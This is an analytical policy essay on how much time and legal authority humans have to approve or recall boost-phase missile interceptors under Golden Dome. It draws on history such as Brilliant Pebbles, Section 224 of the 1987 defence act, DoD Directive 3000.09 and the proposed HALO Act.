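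In an earlier experiment, reported in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) gave 100 people a ten-second deadline to find the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and choose a friendly unit to attack it. Without help, they chose correctly in about 83 per cent of trials. With advice that was always right, they reached 94 per cent. With advice that was right 80 per cent of the time, they averaged about 89 per cent, but when the advice was wrong, and a human check was most needed, they did worse than they had without help.

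An officer who has to approve a boost-phase interception is more like Holbrook's volunteers than like the cadets. The launch is thousands of kilometres away, and the officer sees the software's label before forming an independent opinion. Training should help, as it may have helped the cadets, but the officer still has only the evidence on the screen.

Evidence from real wars is disputed. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers who approved an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds without examining how it had chosen them. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to approve targets were probably wrong. In their view, the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

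### A proposed five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress.

The group argues that training and good screen design cannot help an operator who has no time to think. It chose a five-second minimum because drivers understood almost nothing in less than three seconds and gained little after seven. A legal minimum would also make human approval normal and require the armed forces to justify exceptions. The group expects the drawbacks to be small because Aegis and Patriot already give their supervisors a few seconds.

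The group says the pause should not be much longer, citing research in which position reports about ten seconds old made it harder to tell friend from foe. This is weak support for a limit on thinking time, because the harm came from old data, and an officer can keep receiving fresh data while thinking for ten seconds.

The proposal exempts defences that have to react too quickly to allow a pause, such as systems that protect vehicles from rockets, systems that shoot down artillery shells, and "other inbound intercepts". Boost-phase defence would probably be exempt too.

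The exemption is also flawed because it depends on the machine classifying the target correctly. In 2003 Patriot classified both the Tornado and the F/A-18 as missiles. A rule that exempted missile interceptions would therefore have given no protection in the two accidents the group uses to argue for it.

Critics of short approval times can also object that five seconds allows only a rubber stamp. The group's own paper supports this objection, since the group writes there that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process a recommendation and override it. The group replies that five seconds is a minimum and that commanders can require more. But commanders would have little incentive to do so in boost-phase defence, because a longer pause requires many more interceptors. A government could choose five seconds and still point to a record of human approval for every shot.

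### Five, 30 and 90 seconds

The table estimates what a trained and alert operator could contribute to each of the four acts in a decision to fire. Times are counted from when the firing solution appears on the screen. The entries are judgements based on the cases and experiments above, because none of them included a timed boost-phase engagement.

| Act | 5 seconds | 30 seconds | 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
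| Judge whether the launch is real | Notice an obvious fault in the display | Compare two independent sensor feeds, if both are on the console | Ask another command post what it sees |
| Judge whether it is hostile | Apply what the operator already knew, such as notice of a test | Check the launch site and heading against a list of announced launches | See whether more launches follow, though the intent may remain unclear |
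| Authorise fire | Press the button, if the operator already has authority | Approve or refuse after a brief check | Get the consent of a superior who is already on the line |
| Assign an interceptor | Accept the computer's choice | Choose from a short list, for a single missile | Review the choice for a few missiles, but not for a large salvo |

Authorising fire is the only one of these acts that a person can reliably complete in five seconds, and only because someone else has already granted the authority. In thirty seconds, an operator can make a real check if the evidence is within reach, but may not do so. On the *Vincennes*, the air-defence adviser had 20 to 30 seconds to look at the altitude on the nearest console but did not look at it.

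Ninety seconds would allow a short consultation, but that much time is rarely available. Against a solid-fuelled ICBM that burns for three minutes, taking 90 seconds to decide would leave the interceptor about 40 seconds to fly. At four kilometres per second, the interceptor could reach the missile only if it started within about 160 kilometres of the meeting point.

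## Can the human decision be made before the launch, or after the interceptor is fired?

Leaders can decide before a launch by setting conditions under which the defence fires at once, or the defence can fire as soon as it has a firing solution and a person can call off the interceptor in flight. Deciding in advance uses up none of the engagement time, but nobody assesses the particular launch. Firing first could give a person up to two minutes to decide against a solid-fuelled ICBM, but interceptors fired at harmless rockets would be wasted. The Pentagon plans to let Golden Dome's operators raise the level of automation as a threat grows, but it has published little about when they could do so.

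### Permission given in advance

The National Research Council concluded in 2012 that the commander of a surface-based boost-phase defence would need standing authority, granted in advance by the president and the defence secretary, to fire immediately after sensors detected a threatening missile. But it judged that boost-phase defence would be infeasible even with no delay for permission, because the interceptors' range was too limited.

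The plans for the Kinetic Energy Interceptor show how such authority would have worked. Its batteries would have stayed at bases in the United States until a crisis, when aircraft would carry them overseas and crews would set them up in about three hours. A higher headquarters would then give the battery commander rules of engagement, which would be "Weapons Free" (permission to fire) when the headquarters expected fighting. Satellites would report any launch directly to the battery, whose command system would evaluate and classify the missile and launch an interceptor.

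People would therefore have made two deliberate decisions, to send the battery and to authorise it to fire, probably with hours or days for each. Orbital interceptors pass over the adversary every day, so they need no deployment in a crisis. Leaders would have to decide explicitly when permission to use them began and ended.

They would also have to express that permission in terms of things the defence can know in the first minute.

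| Condition for firing | When the defence knows it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Launch from a named region | Almost at once | Tests and satellite launches may leave from the same region |
| Heading towards the defended country | At the firing solution, to within about seven degrees | A missile can turn later, and a test can start on the same heading |
| No advance notice of the launch | Before the launch | A notice can be false, or missing from the operators' list |
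| A minimum number of launches | After the last launch needed to reach that number | The defence may lose its chance to stop the first missile |
| A raised state of alert | Before the launch | A surprise attack comes when the alert is low |

Requiring several launches before firing is the best protection against shooting down a single test flight, but it also means the defence never shoots at a one-missile attack, and it delays the response to a larger one. Suppose the rule requires three launches, and an adversary fires a solid-fuelled missile every 20 seconds. The third takes off 40 seconds after the first, and the defence needs another 45 seconds to confirm it. By then, 40 seconds have passed since the defence had a firing solution for the first missile, so an interceptor that could have travelled 520 kilometres to meet it can travel only 360.

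A government can give an officer or software standing authority to fire. An officer can still refuse, at least for an obvious reason such as a display fault. Software fires whenever the data match the preset conditions, even if the data are wrong.

### Brilliant Pebbles

The Strategic Defense Initiative planned to go much further in this direction with Brilliant Pebbles. The Initiative's earlier design kept interceptors in large orbiting "garages", and one Soviet anti-satellite weapon could have destroyed a garage and all its interceptors. Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposed scattering thousands of small interceptors instead. *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom, 2004), a history by a Missile Defense Agency historian, quotes Wood's claim that each interceptor could do its work "with no external supervision or coaching".

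Gattuso (1990) described the design in *Brilliant Pebbles*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported it. Each interceptor was about a metre long and weighed less than 45 kilograms with fuel. A wide-angle camera could detect a missile by its light or heat, and the interceptor found its own position by matching the stars in view against stored pictures. A computer the size of a pack of cards used this information to track the missile and steer the interceptor into its path.

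Besides speed, cost and the vulnerability of central satellites were reasons for so much autonomy. In 1989 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, compared autonomous interceptors with central control. Interceptors that chose their own targets would choose less efficiently, so the defender would need more of them. But JASON thought the extra interceptors would probably cost less than a central battle manager. The defence would also not depend on a few valuable satellites that were hard to protect.

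People on the ground still had to switch the system on. According to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992), the interceptors could select targets and leave their orbits to hit them "once enabled by human command". Gattuso said the order could go through a satellite in geosynchronous orbit or pass from one interceptor to the next.

Gattuso argued that this requirement ruled out accidental attacks on test flights and peaceful launches. But it would have protected those launches only while the constellation was disabled. The order authorised the constellation to intercept hostile missiles and left the choice of targets to the interceptors. If a satellite launcher had taken off while the constellation was enabled, the interceptors could have mistaken it for a hostile missile.

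The order to enable the constellation also had to arrive in time. If commanders waited for the first warning, they would have had the same few seconds as for any other approval, and would have gained time only against later missiles in the attack. If they enabled the constellation earlier, during a crisis, they would have been giving standing authority. GAO noted that the programme's computer simulations assumed values for communication delays and for the time ground control would take to give permission. No test had yet confirmed either value.

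General Guetlein, the head of Golden Dome, takes a more favourable view of the old programme. "Brilliant Pebbles worked," he said in a discussion transcribed in the Reagan National Defense Forum's *Defending the Homeland* (2025), but he added that it had been neither scalable nor affordable. Many of the components may have worked, but GAO reported in March 1992 that nobody had built and tested a complete operational interceptor. The programme ended after opposition in Congress and a loss of interest under the Clinton administration, without ever demonstrating that a commander could enable a constellation during a real attack.

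### Firing first and recalling later

A Brilliant Pebbles interceptor would probably have been hard to call back. In orbit, it would have sat inside a protective "life jacket", which according to Baucom supplied its power and communications. It would have shed the life jacket before going into action, and unless it carried a second receiver, nobody could have sent it an order after that.

Other designs keep a link to the interceptor open after it is fired. The Kinetic Energy Interceptor's battery was to send it continuous updates on the missile's position, and the same link could in principle have carried an order to turn away. Space launches offer a closer precedent, because rockets carry a destruct system that lets a person on the ground destroy a rocket that strays from its path. This decision is also being automated. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination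 System* reported that a SpaceX rocket flew in February 2017 with a system that could make the decision by itself.

The time available for recall is the interceptor's fly-out time minus the time needed to carry out the order. A radio signal relayed through a geosynchronous satellite takes only about a quarter of a second, but the system also has to authenticate the order and pass it to the interceptor. If all this takes five seconds and the kill vehicle needs another five to move aside, carrying out the order takes ten seconds. If its thrusters accelerate it sideways at 2 g, the kill vehicle will be about 250 metres off course after five seconds, far enough to miss a missile some 20 metres long.

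The next table uses the earlier example of a solid-fuelled ICBM, in which 130 seconds remain after the firing solution, and an interceptor that averages four kilometres per second.

| Distance to meeting point | Fly-out time | Time to decide before firing | Time to recall if fired at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 km | 50 s | 80 s | 40 s |
| 400 km | 100 s | 30 s | 90 s |
| 500 km | 125 s | 5 s | 115 s |

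Recall is most useful when the nearest interceptor is far away and the operator would otherwise have almost no time. With a nearby interceptor, the operator could hold fire for 80 seconds and then keep the option of recall for another 40. The total is 120 seconds at any of these distances. Against a liquid-fuelled missile that burns for 240 seconds, the total would be 160 seconds. Recall gives no time against a fast-burn booster, because an orbital interceptor could not reach it before burnout. A laser operator can stop a shot only while the beam is still heating the missile.

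Firing first would also improve Lamb's timetable for the Hwasong-18, in which the slowest interceptor arrives 13 seconds too late to protect Fairbanks. If the defence fired it at the start of the 30 seconds allowed for identification rather than at the end, it would arrive 17 seconds early. The defence would identify the rocket while the interceptor was flying, and a person would then have about 35 seconds to recall it.

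Much of the evidence that comes too late to support a decision to fire could still support a recall. The end of a solid-fuelled missile's first stage would be visible about 30 seconds after the earliest interceptor firing. A surface radar 1,000 kilometres from the launch site would begin to detect the missile about 12 seconds later. A minute or more would allow a short call to another command post. North Korea has usually flown its ICBM tests on very steep paths that end in the sea near Japan, and a longer track would help to reveal such a path. But even two minutes of data might not distinguish a test on an ordinary path towards the Pacific from an attack.

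Designers would also have to choose what happens if no order arrives. If the interceptor attacks unless someone recalls it, the person is on the loop, and a broken link or a distracted operator can lead to a mistaken strike. An enemy who could forge a recall order could also disable the defence. If the interceptor instead turns away unless someone confirms the attack, a human stays in the loop until the last ten seconds, but an enemy could protect a missile by jamming the link. A government would prefer the second design to the first if it worried more about false alarms than about a nuclear strike.

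In either case, a recalled interceptor is lost, because it has burned the fuel that took it out of orbit. If the defence fired two interceptors at each of 20 harmless rockets a year, replacing the interceptors would cost $880 million a year, at the $22 million per satellite that CBO assumed. A 30-second pause before firing could require about $300 billion of additional interceptors every five years, or $60 billion a year. On these figures, recalling interceptors is a much cheaper way to give a person time to decide than pausing before firing.

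Firing the interceptors also leaves a gap in coverage until other satellites move into range. An adversary could exploit this by launching a few cheap rockets to draw interceptors out of orbit, then firing real missiles through the gap. Each false alarm would also let the adversary measure how quickly the defence reacts and how many interceptors it sends.

Other countries would see only that the United States had fired. A Russian or Chinese officer who detected dozens of rocket motors igniting over Asia could not tell that an American officer might still recall the interceptors. During a crisis, the recall could come too late to prevent a dangerous response.

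### What Golden Dome plans to do

Golden Dome's published plans concern the level of automation before an interceptor is fired. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) quotes Guetlein as saying on 14 September 2026 that Golden Dome's command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerates.

Guetlein had explained the idea to an industry symposium in August. Operators would choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. Guetlein said that the main use of artificial intelligence would be to combine data from a wide range of sensors, and that it would also be needed to choose the best weapon for each threat, carry out the defensive action and assess the damage.

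This account leaves open whether artificial intelligence would ever authorise fire. A year earlier, according to Defense One, officials had shown companies an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept" without explaining what it would mean in practice. One person at the event said the Pentagon needed such help because Russia or China could attack with hundreds of missiles, leaving little time to deal with them.

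The command system is further along than the orbital interceptors. A consortium of nine companies is helping to develop it, and Golden Dome had held its first two large tests by August 2026, including one at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in June. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, said the tests used new links between sensors and weapons over greater distances than any previous test, according to DefenseScoop. Larger tests are due over the next year if Congress funds them.

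In November the programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that the command system had "passed with flying colors", but DefenseScoop noted that details of the tests were scarce. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a person approved each shot, or how long the approval took.

The Space Force has signed agreements worth up to $3.2 billion for interceptor prototypes with 12 companies, including SpaceX, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Anduril. The companies must pass four tests, or "gates". All 12 passed the first, which covered designs and components, in August. At the second, they must launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space. The Arms Control Association reports that each company that succeeds will win $126 million, and the first to do so will win another $40 million. At the third gate, they must prove that the interceptor works in space, and at the fourth, that it works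 as part of Golden Dome. The procedure for approving or stopping a shot may therefore not get a realistic test with an orbital interceptor until the fourth gate.

Guetlein's peacetime setting could work for weapons that attack warheads later in flight, when people have minutes to decide. It would be much harder to apply to orbital interceptors, unless the Pentagon buys enough of them to give people time to decide.

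A surprise attack would come in peacetime. Guetlein has said that Golden Dome's first priorities are defending against an attack by a rogue state and against "coercive decapitation", a surprise strike on the country's leaders. In a decapitation attack, automation would start at its lowest level, and the people able to raise it might be among the targets.

### Who raises the level of automation, and on what evidence?

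Gopalaswamy and Dant compare Guetlein's plan to a slider and ask who would move it. They write from the standpoint of the industry that hopes to build Golden Dome. They want the government to order the software and rules that connect sensors to weapons as a separate component, and to hire a neutral contractor to integrate it, which would also be a business opportunity. Their questions are still good, and they raise them even though they support Golden Dome, which they call "the right program".

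They also claim that the government has bought sensors and is buying interceptors but "has not yet bought the decision". This is partly an overstatement, since the programme has already tested its command software. But if that software can run at any level of automation, the programme still needs a rule for choosing the level.

Guetlein has said only that "the warfighter" will choose. Air University's *Golden Dome Will Protect Homeland, Provide Layered Defense, Leaders Say* reports that Joint Task Force Gold, a unit of US Northern Command, will operate Golden Dome. The choice could fall to an officer on duty, the task force's commander or the president. An officer on duty could act fastest, but switching the system to full automation would give it every later decision to fire. That is a far larger step than approving one interception, so a government would have good reason to reserve it for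 a senior leader. That leader would have to decide before the first launch, because there would be no time to reach them afterwards.

It is also unclear what evidence would show that the threat had accelerated. If the rule relies on the number of missiles detected, the defence will handle the first missiles at the slower setting. It could also respond to a false alarm by removing the people who might notice the error. Under such a rule, the 1,400 false missiles on NORAD's screens in 1979 would have justified full automation immediately. Intelligence about an adversary's preparations could come earlier and would not depend on the same sensors, but it is often ambiguous.

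Gopalaswamy and Dant also consider what an adversary could do once it learned the rule for raising or lowering the level of automation. It could hold exercises or fire a series of short-range missiles until the United States raised the level, then launch a satellite in the hope that the defence would shoot it down. Or it could avoid every sign of a crisis before a surprise attack to keep the defence at its slowest setting. Keeping the rule secret would make both tactics harder, but other countries would then be less able to avoid triggering the defence by accident.

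Gopalaswamy and Dant suggest the Israeli Home Front Command, which warns civilians of incoming rockets, as a model. A radar detection can set off an alarm within seconds without anyone's approval, because the Israelis wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. The comparison supports careful preparation, but it does not show that the same approach would be safe for interceptors. A mistaken interception could destroy another country's rocket, whereas a false siren sends people to shelters for a few minutes. Golden Dome also will not have thousands of real ICBM attacks to learn from.

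### A decision about an engagement, or about a policy?

If leaders authorise the system to fire at any unannounced ICBM from North Korea, and it shoots one down a week later without further human approval, it is debatable whether a human decided to fire.

The best argument that leaders who approve firing in advance have made the human decision is that they had time to think. They could study the intelligence, consult lawyers and allies, and consider what would happen if the defence made a mistake. An officer with five seconds can do none of this, so the officer's approval might add little judgement. The leaders also knew what they were authorising and can be held responsible for it. Under a proposal published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, military software would similarly carry out "preapproved engagement logic" without any legal authority of its own, and people would test and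 review the conditions beforehand.

Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, compare control over planning an automated system with the power to start or stop it. They ask whether control over planning alone might produce better responses when time is very short, but leave the question open. Giving software standing authority is a form of control through planning.

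The opposing argument is that a decision about an engagement has to take account of the facts of that engagement. The leaders gave permission before the launch, when they could not know whether the sensors would be working or whether the launch would look like a test. They approved attacks on a class of rockets, and software later classified this rocket as one of them. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* warns that as autonomy increases, human judgement is compressed and authority becomes diffuse. If the rocket turned out to be carrying a weather satellite, the leaders could say they had never authorised an attack on it. The officers on duty could say they had made no decision, and the engineers could say they had followed the specification.

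The opposing argument seems stronger for most forms of standing authority. Authorisation is the only one of the four acts in a decision to fire that leaders can complete in advance. Someone or something still has to judge whether the launch is real and whether it is hostile, and a mistake about either would apply the authorisation to the wrong rocket. Standing authority is therefore usually a human decision about a policy rather than a particular launch. Whether it meets the requirements of US law is a separate question.

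An advance authorisation is closer to a decision about a particular engagement when its conditions are more specific. Suppose an adversary has announced that it will attack at noon, and the president authorises the defence to fire at missiles from three named bases for the next six hours. The president is considering a particular attack and already has much of the evidence about intent. A permanent order covering any unannounced rocket from several countries is much further from a decision about an engagement, even if the same president signs it.

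A government could also combine standing authority with recall. Leaders would give advance authority to fire interceptors, and an officer would have to confirm the attack while the interceptors were in flight. With an interceptor 500 kilometres away, the officer would have up to 115 seconds to examine the actual launch, instead of five. This would be a human decision about the engagement, provided the link worked and the officer had evidence independent of the software's label.

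## What does the law require of human decision?

In April 1984 two US senators wanted to know whether anyone would have time to decide before a space-based defence opened fire. Section 224 of the defence authorisation act of December 1987 bars federal agencies from supporting a boost-phase command system that could fire without an "affirmative human decision". A system in which an officer approves each shot meets this requirement, but one in which the officer can only stop a shot probably does not. The wording is least clear about whether permission given to software in advance would count, and a defence with no time to wait for an officer would most need that permission.

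### The hearing of April 1984

Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden raised the matter at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on 25 April 1984. The committee's record is titled *Strategic Defense and Anti-Satellite Weapons*. Roland (2002) summarises the exchange in *Strategic Computing*, a history of a Pentagon computing programme.

One of the witnesses was Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Tsongas and Biden worried about a system that could act by itself against what looked like a Soviet attack, while the missiles' engines were still burning. They asked how long the United States would have to decide whether to fire, and whether the president could realistically learn of the launch and make an informed decision.

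Cooper dismissed this as hypothetical. When the senators persisted, he called Tsongas's argument spurious and suggested that Biden was turning the hearing into a "carnival". Biden told Cooper that he did not want the programme "in the hands of a man like you". According to Roland, Cooper privately shared the senators' distrust of the Strategic Defense Initiative and doubted that it could work, but was trying to support the administration.

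The question could be answered roughly even then. Carter's paper of the same month put the Soviet SS-18's burn time at about 300 seconds. Barton and colleagues later estimated that the warning satellites of the day would have needed about 80 seconds to supply a firing solution for a liquid-fuelled missile. With a five-second margin and an interceptor that took 100 seconds to arrive, just under two minutes would have remained for a decision. An officer on duty might have decided in that time, but a president who was asleep or travelling almost certainly could not have.

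Some computer scientists in a new group, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, considered computers too unreliable to control weapons in a nuclear war. Critics of the Initiative also argued that nobody knew how to write an error-free program complex enough to run a layered defence. Section 224 addresses the senators' concern more than these doubts about reliability, since it requires a human decision but sets no standard for the software that informs it.

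### What Section 224 forbids

A single sentence in the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987) forbids any federal agency to "plan for, fund, or otherwise support" the development of certain command and control systems for strategic defence against ballistic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase. The ban covers systems that would permit the defence to "initiate the directing of damaging or lethal fire" without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority".

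The ban applies to every federal agency, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by handing the work to the Energy Department's weapons laboratories. It does not directly bind a company that spends its own money. But such a company would need a government customer, and an agency that paid to develop the system further would break the law.

Section 224 bars agencies from building software that could fire by itself at a missile in its boost phase, even if the operators promise never to use that capability.

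General Guetlein has described a command system for Golden Dome with any level of automation up to "fully automated". Read literally, Section 224 forbids agencies even to plan a fully automated setting for boost-phase weapons. The Pentagon could comply by reserving that setting for weapons that attack warheads later in flight. It could also defend standing authority by arguing that the officer who selects the setting makes the affirmative decision. If neither approach worked, it would have to ask Congress to change the law.

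The section requires a human decision only in the phases that leave the least time for one, and it does not cover midcourse or terminal defences. The requirement makes the most difference in the boost phase, because a designer has little reason to leave people out of a defence that gives them ten minutes to decide.

The word "strategic" also limits the ban, and the section does not define it. Defending American cities against ICBMs is surely strategic, but defending troops in the field against short-range missiles probably is not, even if the defence attacks those missiles during their boost phase. An orbital interceptor might do both jobs under one command system, which would still have to meet the requirement for its strategic job.

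The section sets no penalty and requires no report to Congress. If an agency ignored it, Congress's most practical remedies would be hearings and control of the budget.

### Is Section 224 still in force?

Section 224, which requires a human decision, appears in full in the government's compilation of the act of Congress dated 6 February 2025, with no sign of repeal. Congress has amended this part of the act at least twice without changing that requirement. It repealed the neighbouring Section 222 through an act of January 2011, and it updated Section 223, on transfers of technology to the Soviet Union, to refer to Russia and the other successor states.

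The compilation is too early to include any changes made by the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 or by later legislation. An agency or contractor relying on Section 224 today would also need to check those acts.

The provision is easy to overlook because it has no section number of its own in the US Code, the official arrangement of federal statutes by subject. The Code's editors attached it as a note to section 2431 of Title 10, which concerns schedules for buying weapons. Congress has since renumbered section 2431 as section 4205 (U.S. Code, *Weapon systems for which procurement funding requested in budget*). A provision printed as a note has the same legal force as a numbered section.

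The end of the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1993 probably did not end the requirement in Section 224. The section's heading still refers to "SDI architecture", but its operative sentence does not mention the Initiative and covers boost-phase strategic defence in general. American courts may use a heading to interpret unclear text, but they do not normally let it narrow clear text.

A later law creates a more serious complication because it ordered orbital interceptors without mentioning human decisions. In December 2017 Congress directed the Missile Defense Agency to develop a layer of these interceptors capable of boost-phase defence, if money was available, and to make it operational "at the earliest practicable date". According to the U.S. Code notes, the plan was to include a test bed for the fire-control system and possibly a live intercept in fiscal 2022.

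This silence probably leaves Section 224 intact. Courts are reluctant to find that a new statute has repealed an old one without mentioning it, especially if an agency can obey both. The Missile Defense Agency could have obeyed both by building orbital interceptors whose command system required a person's approval. However, the 2017 law called for a "regionally focused" layer, and a lawyer could argue that a regional defence is not a strategic one.

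### Testing designs against the text

The table applies Section 224 to the main ways of including a person. The results are interpretations of the statute's wording, and a court or government lawyer might disagree with some of them.

| Design | Is there an affirmative human decision? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| An officer approves each shot | Yes | Allowed |
| Leaders authorise an officer in advance, and the officer fires | Yes, by the officer | Allowed |
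| Leaders authorise software in advance, and the software fires | Yes, but before the launch | Unclear |
| The software fires unless a supervisor stops it | Not for that launch | Forbidden, unless activating the system counts |
| The interceptor leaves at once but turns away unless an officer confirms the attack | Yes, but after it has left | Unclear |
| The interceptor leaves at once and attacks unless an officer recalls it | Not for that launch | Forbidden, unless activating the system counts |

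An officer's approval of each shot meets the requirement in Section 224 even if it is nearly worthless as a check. The section sets no minimum time for the decision and does not require the officer to have evidence beyond the software's recommendation, so an officer who presses the button two seconds after a prompt appears has made an affirmative decision.

The officer also needs an "appropriate level of authority", but the section doesn't specify a rank. Tsongas and Biden had asked about the president, and Congress could have required a presidential decision. Its wording instead allows a much more junior officer to decide, if the chain of command has properly delegated the authority.

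A design in which the supervisor can only veto is much harder to reconcile with the text, because the word "affirmative" would be redundant if inaction counted as a decision to fire. The best defence of this design is that somebody made an affirmative decision earlier by switching the system on, but its legality then again depends on standing authority.

There is a reasonable case that giving software standing authority satisfies the law. Congress could easily have required a decision "for each engagement", but it did not. Armed forces often grant permission to fire in advance, through rules of engagement. The law's reference to a level of authority also fits a president or senior commander who grants such permission at least as well as it fits an officer at a console.

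The history of Brilliant Pebbles gives this reading some support. The government funded the programme for several years after 1987, even though its interceptors were designed to choose their own targets once a person had enabled them. Officials may have concluded that the enabling order met the requirement. But GAO's description of the design includes no legal opinion, and an agency's practice is weaker evidence of a law's meaning than a court ruling.

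The opposing argument starts from the wording of Section 224, which allows the defence to initiate fire only "by" a human decision. Under standing authority, the immediate cause of the shot is a match between sensor data and stored conditions, and the leader who approved those conditions may not know that a launch has taken place. Almost every weapon also needs a person to switch it on at some point. If that were enough to count as a human decision to fire, Section 224 would forbid little beyond a system that could activate itself.

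The opposing case is stronger when the order is permanent and covers any unannounced ICBM, because that would let a computer do almost exactly what the senators feared in 1984. A six-hour permission covering three named bases, as in the earlier example, would be easier to defend. Section 224 does not specify where the line between the two falls.

Launching an interceptor before deciding whether to attack raises the separate question of when "fire" begins. "Initiate the directing of" seems to refer to the earliest step, and launching an interceptor towards a predicted meeting point looks like that step. But if the interceptor turns away unless an officer confirms the attack, it cannot damage anything without a human decision, except by accident. A government could therefore make a respectable argument that this design is lawful. The argument would be much weaker for an interceptor that attacks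 unless someone recalls it, because it could then destroy the target if the officer did nothing.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon also has a general policy on automated weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, describes the new version as the first major update.

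The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic tests. According to the department's announcement of the policy, the people who authorise or operate the weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

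The main criticism is that nobody can tell how much judgement is appropriate. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the update a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text. The Arms Control Association notes that the new version still doesn't explain the phrase. A flexible standard is useful because a torpedo and a missile defence allow very different amounts of time, but it is also hard to break. An official could argue that five seconds of judgement is appropriate whenever a decision has to be made in that time.

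"Appropriate" also applies to different things in the two texts. In Section 224 it describes the authority of the person who decides, and an affirmative decision is still required. The directive uses it for the amount of judgement, which people might exercise when they design the weapon, write its rules or send it into service. Standing authority given to software is therefore easier to reconcile with the directive than with the statute. The statute prevails where the two conflict, and the Pentagon can rewrite its directive without asking Congress.

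The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it normally requires senior officials to review each one before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Some defences against very fast or very large attacks are exempt from this review if a person supervises them. The exemption covers the local defence of staffed installations and of crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles. The weapon may be some distance from the installation if a network connects them.

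Aegis and Patriot fit this description well. Orbital interceptors do not, because protecting a continent is hardly "local defense". When an interceptor over Asia has to leave, the missile's heading is still too uncertain for anyone to know that it is aimed at, say, an air base in North Dakota rather than at a city. That uncertainty weakens a possible Pentagon argument that the interceptor is part of a networked defence of the base.

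The exemption also assumes that the supervisor has time to step in, which may not be true of an orbital defence. The safest reading is that an orbital defence able to select and engage missiles by itself needs the senior review. Senior officials could still approve the design, subject to Section 224.

### Who may decide on the government's behalf

Section 1654 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 makes engagement decisions a governmental function. The obvious effect is to prevent contractors from making them. This matters for Golden Dome because private companies are building the prototype interceptors and helping to develop the command system. Without such a rule, a company that owned and ran a constellation of interceptors might offer interception as a service.

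Calling the decision governmental leaves open whether a person must approve each shot. A government might argue that it makes the decision when its computer applies rules its officials have approved. This argument weakens as a contractor's choices have more effect on the outcome. Suppose a company's engineers choose a classifier's training data and the confidence level at which it labels a rocket an ICBM. If officials approve both without understanding them, the government will formally have made the decision, but the engineers will have determined much of the result.

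### The HALO Act

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or HALO Act, would put many of the directive's requirements into law and make several of them stricter. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on 8 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. It would apply to weapons that use artificial intelligence for tasks such as recommending, prioritising or engaging targets. It would probably cover Golden Dome, since Guetlein expects artificial intelligence to help choose a weapon for each threat.

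The bill's definitions are clearer than those of Section 224. Under the bill, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human input, even when a supervisor can override it. An officer who could only stop the weapon would therefore be supervising an autonomous weapon.

A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has already selected. The HALO Act gives a particular flight of enemy aircraft as an example of a specific group, and it excludes general classes of targets, such as one model of tank. Software permitted to fire at any ICBM from North Korea would therefore be autonomous. If a commander instead selected the missiles visible at three named bases, the software might count as semi-autonomous.

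The bill would hold a designated commander accountable for each engagement "or class of engagements". This would be the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon, so probably a general rather than the officer at the console. That commander would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force. Because one commander can answer for a class of engagements, the bill appears to leave some room for standing authority. The bill would also require limits on targets, area and time, and records detailed enough to reconstruct what the software and its operators did.

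Under the rule on lost communications, an uncrewed weapon whose link failed or became unreliable would not be allowed to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. An orbital interceptor that an officer had assigned to a particular missile could continue its attack. One that software had launched without an officer's decision would have to abandon the attack unless the officer's confirmation had already arrived. An interceptor designed to attack unless recalled would break this rule. Brilliant Pebbles would probably have broken it too if its interceptors had lost contact with the ground after a person enabled them.

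The rule prevents a broken link from turning a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one. It also gives an enemy a good reason to jam the link, since jamming could protect every missile that an officer had not yet selected as a target.

However, the bill might exempt boost-phase defence from its requirements on design, senior review and prohibited uses. The exemption would apply to systems employed exclusively against incoming missiles and similar weapons, but only if there is too little time for a person to authorise each engagement and death or serious injury is not a reasonably foreseeable consequence.

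The condition about time is awkward because the time available depends partly on what the government buys. On the earlier estimate for ten missiles like the Hwasong-18, a fleet of about 13,000 interceptors would leave no time for a decision, while about 27,000 would leave 30 seconds. A government that bought the smaller fleet could claim the exception because of a shortage of time that its own purchase had caused. Even with a given fleet, whether the condition is met could change from minute to minute as the satellites move. The bill does not specify whether the Pentagon should apply the condition to the whole system or to each launch.

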